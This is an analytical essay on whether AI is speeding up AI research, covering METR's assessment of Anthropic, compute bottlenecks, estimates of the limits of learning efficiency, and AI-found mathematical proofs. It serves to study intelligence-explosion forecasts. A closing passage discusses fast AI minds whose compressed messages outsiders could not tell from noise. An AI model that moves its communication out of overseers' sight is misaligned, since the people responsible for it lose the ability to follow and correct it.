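Writing code is only part of AI research. Suppose it takes up 40% of a researcher's time, and the rest goes on choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the job would go less than 1.7 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already encountered it when agents began producing far more code and the people who review code became the new bottleneck.

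Extra code is also less valuable on average. In October 2025, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Some of the extra work is useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But no one would have spent four years on it, so counting it as four years saved exaggerates the gain.

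Surveys have a different weakness, in that people judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR (2026) ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (range 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks AI probably does speed programmers up by now, but its follow-up trial couldn't measure by how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey. Staff estimates have since risen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double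 what they had reported a few months earlier.

Even if each researcher worked several times faster, progress would speed up by less, because experiments would take as long as before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times faster for overall progress to double. Anthropic had guessed they would need roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which means working about 40 times faster. The two guesses differ mainly over how well faster work can make up for a limited supply of experiments, which is also the dispute over the elasticity of substitution.

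### What METR found inside Anthropic

A better approach is to measure the models themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had seen test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. They had also interviewed about 15 key employees.

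The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering everything else they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project estimated a speedup of about 2, and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

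METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. If so, software progress must have accelerated by more than the index did. Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models were gaining 0.55 units a year on their scale, about 0.3 from software and 0.25 from extra compute. If the total rose 1.9-fold to about 1.05 units a year while compute still added 0.25, software's contribution would have grown from 0.3 to 0.8, more than two and a half times its earlier rate. This figure is only a rough guide because the estimates describe the whole field rather than Anthropic.

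Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing research, again with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

That is far below the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. If overall progress follows a power law in researchers' speed, a true 12-fold gain would speed up progress about 2.9 times using Redwood Research's guess at the exponent and 1.6 times using Anthropic's. The 1.6 is close to METR's figure. But Redwood's guess would match that figure just as well if the staff were really working only three or four times faster. That seems more likely than a true 12-fold gain, given how people overrated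 themselves in the 2025 trial.

The assessment is weakest where it attributes faster progress to AI, because progress can accelerate for other reasons. For example, Epoch AI dates an acceleration to April 2024, when models could do very little research. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, part of the year it measured.

The index could be misleading in either direction. Its tasks have answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at everything else. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look faster by comparison. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, and some growth rates were still increasing when METR finished. The result also depends on a few models that nobody outside the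 company can test. Without the newest of them, Anthropic had calculated a speedup of 1.7.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that a full account of what drives the speedup would be "a roadmap for others to go faster". METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely.

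Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to want its progress to look fast. But its public report in August had given a lower estimate, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR saw both the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A doubling therefore looks like a fair central estimate for one company on one kind of task, though a speedup of only 1.3 times would also fit what METR saw.

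### Better models from modest training runs

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure McCandlish gave. IT之家 reports that many used far fewer.

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A Claude model just under Kaplan's line would have used about five times as much. By the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, five times the compute adds 0.27 units of capability, about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The Claude models of 2026, which can work on a programming job for hours without help, are ahead of GPT-4 by much more than that, so most of the difference must have come from better software.

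This strongly supports the claim that software can greatly increase what a given amount of training compute achieves. It gives weaker support to the claim that software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, because Kaplan's figure covers only the computation used to train each model. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly used a tenth of its research compute for the final training of released models. If Anthropic divides its compute the same way, then for a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, another 9 × 10²⁶ went to experiments and other runs. A model can also learn from text that a larger model generated, and a count of the first model's training compute may leave out the larger model's computation.

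Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. He also proposes that companies wait a while before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. This wait would lengthen the generation time in Ord's account, and it would have little point if AI contributed nothing to the next model.

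### Research with a score, and without one

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents carried out a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this with today's models, researchers let a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one, then see how much of its potential the stronger model reaches:

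share of gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 90%. Recovering 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to about 67%, and recovering 97% would bring it to about 89%.

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Two people working ordinary hours would have worked about 80 hours in that week, so the agents had about ten times as long, but $22 an hour is cheap for research of this quality.

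There were two important limits. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect to see the second limit often, as ideas that work in small experiments disappoint in large models.

Agents are strongest when they can immediately measure whether an idea has worked. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The comparison with people is fair, but the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold speedup should not be expected in real training runs.

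A "shadow evaluation" in 2026 tested agents on work that has no such score. The agents wrote a paper on each of two research questions taken from human projects that were then unpublished. The original researchers rejected both papers. Two questions are too few to show how often agents would fail, and researchers may be hard on papers that compete with their own. But Chan and colleagues note that another automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where the standard is usually lower than at the main conference. They also mention that GPT-6 still fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

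Choosing what to do next lies somewhere between these cases. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and by April Mythos Preview did 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

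The interviews by Field and colleagues pointed to the same division between carrying out ideas and having them. Anthropic argues that this division matters less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That reasonably describes the past few years, when each round of scaling up could use more chips. With a fixed number of chips, progress would depend more on new ideas, and agents are still weakest at judging which ones are worth pursuing.

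### How forecasters moved

The AI Futures Project, a group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says all of its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of such AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

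Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR's result was well above what some forecasters had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's result gave anyone who shared his view good reason to revise it, although 1.3 is also the low end of METR's range.

thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the share of work that Claude leads, which rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. Todd calculates that Claude would be leading most of Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Progress may be slower than this, because the first quarter of the work to be automated was presumably the easiest, and the shadow evaluation suggests that some of the rest is much harder.

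These forecasts depend partly on the measurements, so if METR overestimated AI's contribution, the AI Futures Project has probably shifted its forecasts too far. The forecasts also concern what AI companies will achieve with all their resources, including the data centres they are building, so even a correct forecast for 2027 wouldn't show that software improvements alone could have achieved the same.

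### The chips and the staff kept growing

OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have let them try more ideas. But OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown significantly, so part of the increase may come from having more chips.

Agents and experiments draw on the same supply of chips. OpenAI could expand both because its supply was growing, but a developer with a fixed supply would have to cut one to expand the other, unless the models needed less compute to run.

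OpenAI's researchers evidently had more experiments waiting in August than their chips could run. After tests suggested that the company's new Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, it restricted where staff could run the model. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models quickly took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

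Human effort wasn't fixed either. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and only occasionally by contributing something on its own. People chose the goals, corrected the agents and decided which results to trust. The records therefore measure what people and AI achieve together, not how fast AI would improve without human help.

By the rough calculation above, software was adding about 0.8 units of capability a year at Anthropic by 2026, more than software and extra compute together had added before. If Anthropic had received no new chips after October 2025 and its software had still improved at that rate, its models would have gained capability about 1.5 times as fast as they used to. With fewer experiments, the software would presumably have improved more slowly, but how much more slowly is not publicly known. METR examined whether a shortage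 of compute for experiments was holding Anthropic back and saw no sign that it would do so within a year, presumably with the chips the company expected to have. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

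## How far today's AI software is from its limits

Software can't keep improving forever on a fixed set of chips. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 640 billion bits, so it can hold at most 2^(640 billion) different programs. That number is huge but finite, so on any given test one of those programs scores at least as high as all the others. Once an AI is running that program, further research can't raise its score.

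The return to research effort, r, therefore has to fall below 1 at some point and reach zero at the limit. We can't infer from this argument where the limit is. Self-improvement would soon stall if today's software could become only ten times better, but if it could become a trillion times better, the limit might not matter for a long time.

In Forethought's simulations, r falls by the same amount each time the software doubles in quality. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1, and progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings. With a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, that happens when the software is about 70 times better, and the other nine orders of magnitude come more and more slowly. If r starts at 2.4, acceleration lasts for more than half the distance. The steady decline is only an assumption. Returns might fall much sooner, because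 large gains need experiments too big for the available chips, or they might hold up until the software is nearly perfect.

### A person as the benchmark

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calculates from this limit that conventional chips could become about three million times more energy-efficient. Nobody knows of a similar law that sets the minimum computation needed to learn something. The best evidence we have about that minimum comes from people, who become experts using only the computation in their own brains.

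In Forethought's estimate, Davidson and Houlden assume that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so thirty years of learning takes a person about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that training an AI able to automate all AI research would take 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest company could manage by 2030. Training the AI would therefore take 10,000 times as much computation as a person's learning, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Both numbers are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden give a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

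The figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) considers estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Neurons don't do arithmetic the way chips do, so any estimate depends on which details of a neuron's behaviour matter.

The comparison also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's learning rules. A child is born with those rules, but an AI developer has to discover equally good ones. Human learning therefore shows that much more efficient learning is probably possible, but not how hard it would be to find the rules for it.

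AI is much further behind people in its use of data than in its use of computation. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. But training GPT-4 took only about 20 times as much computation as Davidson and Houlden estimate a person uses in their first 30 years.

### Beyond the brain

People don't learn as efficiently as possible either, so Forethought adds further gains.

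| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times | Extrapolation from language models |
| Studying only what the job requires | 3 to 10 times | How people spend their time |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guess |
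| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Rough calculation from IQ |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Copies that share thoughts directly | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

Multiplying the low figures gives a gain of about 7,000-fold, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ones gives about 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 looked extreme and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives their total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The four guesses account for about half of the further gains at both ends of the range.

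We have good reasons to expect at least some gain from each source. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse can change only in response to nearby activity, whereas an AI's training algorithm can adjust every weight according to its effect on the final answer. Evolution also leaves clumsy designs in place. For example, one of the giraffe's nerves runs from the head down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. But we can't infer from this whether better designs would make learning 3 times or 100 times as efficient.

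The largest gain in the table is also doubtful. It comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on how to divide computation between network size and data, which suggests about 20 pieces of data for each weight. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but, on Davidson and Houlden's count, takes in one piece of data a second, or about 10⁹ in 30 years. By DeepMind's rule, that is two million times too little. DeepMind's formula implies that a network with roughly 300 million weights, trained on about 8 billion pieces of data, would match the brain's performance with 50,000 times less computation.

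GPT-2, which had five times as many weights as that, could write a coherent paragraph but couldn't do an expert's work. The brain doesn't follow the formula, because it gets far more from each experience than a language model does. People might still learn a great deal more if they could study for a thousand years, but we can't use the behaviour of language models to calculate how much. Without this item, the further gains would be about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

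The calculation from IQ has better support. It assumes that doubling the computation in a person's learning would add about 30 points, so a gain of 100 points would correspond to about ten times the computation. Brain volumes typically differ from the average by about 10%, and the correlation between volume and test scores is 0.24. On those figures, doubling a brain's size would add about 26 points, which is close to the assumed 30. However, both estimates are extrapolations, because nobody has tested a person with a brain twice the normal size or one who was 100 points above the top of the scale.

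### What the total means

Forethought's estimate of sixteen orders of magnitude describes how much more capable an AI could become with the same training computation. At the upper limit, the best software would achieve with 10²⁸ operations what the first AI able to automate research would need 10⁴⁴ to achieve. Forethought expects developers to reach the limit much sooner when reducing the computation needed to train an equally capable AI, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Reducing it by a factor of 10¹⁶ would mean producing an expert researcher with only 10¹² operations, which a phone can do in about a second.

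The bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range is six orders of magnitude. They cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that this would let a company run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, each noticeably more capable and thinking four times as fast. If he is right, even the bottom of the range would be a very large gain.

Readers objected that the paper's formal presentation makes these guesses look better founded than they are. One had read it carefully twice and found no argument for most of the ranges, such as why better teaching material should help by a factor of at most 300, and not 3,000 or 3 million. The reader worried that people would see 40 pages, an economic growth model and a computer simulation and assume there was evidence to match.

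Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing it down lets other people change the assumptions. But he agreed that the estimate for better learning algorithms was especially poorly grounded. He got such figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess, and he thought he had probably understated the uncertainty. He also added warnings to the paper.

The criticism is fair, and it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. The true distance could be 3 orders of magnitude or 25, and the simulations include neither value. Past gains don't resolve the uncertainty. When Davidson and Houlden wrote, the largest gain they could find in Epoch AI's records was a hundredfold reduction over three years in the computation needed to match GPT-2. Their lowest estimate of the distance to the limits is 10,000 times larger than that gain.

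### Starting from 10²⁶ operations

The total also depends on how much computation it would take to train the first AI able to automate AI research. An earlier version of the estimate, by Davidson and colleagues, assumed 10²⁹ operations, their projection for GPT-6. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. None of them can yet do all of AI research, but suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could.

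| Training computation | Orders of magnitude above human learning | Total room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ (February 2025 estimate) | 5 | 9 to 17 |
| 10²⁸ (August 2025 estimate) | 4 (range 2 to 6) | 6 to 16 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 (range 0 to 4) | 4 to 14 |

The middle of the range fell from 13 to 11, then to 9. Half of the first drop came from changing the assumed computation and half from lowering the guesses about what lies beyond the brain.

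With 10²⁶ operations, the total is lower because researchers would already have found some of the possible improvements before AI took over. The total would not fall for a company with enough chips for a training run of 10²⁸ operations, because it could use the spare computation to train a model with 100 times as many operations. This is the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described. A company with only enough chips for 10²⁶ would have less room to improve.

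The lower starting point also weakens the evidence for large gains. Human learning is the only real example in the estimate, and it now accounts for two of the nine orders of magnitude in the middle of the range. If a brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second rather than 10¹⁵, human learning accounts for none of them, and the whole estimate depends on the list of further gains.

A shorter distance would also make acceleration less likely. Forethought lowered its estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2 because it assumed that the limit was about 10 orders of magnitude away and that people would cover three of them before AI took over the research. By the same method, r would be about 1.1 if the limit were 8 orders of magnitude away and 0.7 if it were 5.

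Still, if each jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, even four orders of magnitude would produce more than one such jump, and nine would produce three. Only a much more pessimistic estimate would rule out large gains.

### A limit on multiplying matrices

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how fast a computer could possibly do a task. In autumn 2026, AI models produced two important results of this kind, one of which concerns the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computation.

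That operation is matrix multiplication, in which a computer combines two grids of numbers into a third. For grids with n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected that it would eventually be brought arbitrarily close to 2.

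Two proofs by OpenAI's models put the exponent at exactly 9/4, or 2.25. In October the company published a method that gets arbitrarily close to this exponent, and in November it published a proof that no method has a lower one. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the November proof shows that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. OpenAI's computer-checked version of that proof covers only methods that use no division.

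Kasanmascheff outlines the proof in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The proof starts with a network of operations that sorts a list and then compares neighbours to find repeats. If an exponent below 9/4 were possible, mathematicians could compress many of these networks into one that is smaller than the known minimum for checking that many lists, which is a contradiction.

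Large language models use grids with around 10,000 rows. At that size, the textbook method needs about 10¹² multiplications and the proven minimum is about 5 × 10⁸, so no method could reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of about 2,000. An exponent of 2 alone might have allowed a reduction by a factor of about 10,000.

Developers can't expect anything like that saving in practice. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) explains that the exponent describes what happens as the grids grow without limit. Real speed also depends on constant factors, memory access, parallel computing and chip design. A method with a better exponent can be much slower on grids of any useful size.

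The limit doesn't prevent AI from becoming much more efficient either, because it applies only to multiplying arbitrary grids of numbers exactly. Developers can round the numbers, skip parts of the network or find an architecture that needs fewer multiplications. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated is a reduction in the number of operations, so it didn't depend on multiplying grids faster.

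### A limit that turned out to be false

The other result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to determine whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

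In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof by an AI model. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of OpenAI's running time as:

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The O means "at most some constant times". The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false, but the exponent stays close to n for any realistic n. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 97% of n for a million variables and 46% of n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every choice only when there are more than 10^10,000 variables. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

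According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that the result does not affect how such formulas are solved in practice. Existing programs already solve many useful formulas quickly, because most practical formulas are much easier than the hardest cases, which are the ones the hypothesis concerns.

The disproof does show that a widely accepted limit can be wrong. Computational Complexity gives examples of other problems whose minimum times researchers had derived from the exponential time hypothesis. One was an exponential minimum for finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Researchers have other reasons to think that problem is hard, but this minimum has lost its support. An estimate of the limits of learning has much weaker foundations than the hypothesis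 had, so we should be even less confident in it.

The two results are more encouraging as examples of what AI can discover. AI models found what people had missed in 57 years of studying matrix multiplication and 27 years of studying the hypothesis. According to Tamindir, a Claude model worked out the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human help. If AI can do the same for learning algorithms, it may find large improvements that researchers have overlooked. However, a computer can check a proof without training anything, while testing a new learning algorithm requires training experiments.

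### What efficiency can't buy

Even perfect software couldn't predict everything. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow roughly exponentially:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the number of days the error takes to double. If d is 1.5, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately delays the same error by only five days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues got a similar figure from detailed weather models in 2019, when useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reached about ten days ahead. They estimated that measurements ten times as accurate could add up to five days.

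Better software helps up to a point. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast made a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on one machine, while the leading conventional system took hours on a supercomputer. GraphCast was also more accurate on about 90% of the measures. It used thousands of times less computation per forecast, but this didn't make ten-week forecasts possible.

Reasoning also can't supply a fact that existing data leave open. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but their theory didn't fix its mass. Only in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around, did they learn that the particle was about 133 times as heavy as a proton. A cleverer physicist might have designed a cheaper experiment, but would still have had to run one.

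Some tasks have little room left for improvement. The best known route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than that. In draughts, even a perfect player can only draw against another perfect player.

Extra intelligence can still be valuable in many areas. Nobody has a nearly perfect treatment for Alzheimer's disease or a nearly perfect battery, and in a competition a slight advantage can decide who wins. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers how AI could improve on human experts in mental simulation and pattern recognition. It concludes that the limits on prediction are real but don't limit AI much in practice, and that AI might master subjects that are currently too hard for people. That seems right for subjects where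 people are far from the best possible performance, which probably includes most of science.

### Whether an explosion would mean anything

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who designed AIXI, questions what it would mean for intelligence to explode in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He and Shane Legg had earlier proposed a general measure of intelligence:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

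An environment is any task or world that a computer could simulate. V is how well the AI does in it, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so simpler environments count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the total can't exceed 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score but would need unlimited computation.

By this measure, intelligence can't grow without limit, and an AI that scores 0.6 can never become twice as intelligent. But a score with a maximum can make an important improvement look small. An AI that goes from 0.98 to 0.99 has halved its failures, and the newly solved problems might include all the ones people care about most. Whether growth looks explosive depends partly on the scale, as in Ord's point about chess ratings.

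Hutter also distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. If a computer running both a simulated world and the minds living in it becomes twice as fast, those minds notice nothing, except that events outside seem to happen more slowly. People outside see the same thoughts in half the time. If the minds keep getting faster and more intelligent, outsiders may become unable to follow them. Perfectly compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode them, so an outsider might be unable to tell an intelligence explosion from meaningless activity.

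This is more plausible for a society of minds that keeps to itself than for an AI that works for people. A company would notice if its AI produced better medicines or proofs, even if nobody could follow how it found them. People can still follow AI's discoveries with some effort. Within days of OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, Computational Complexity reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler disproof.
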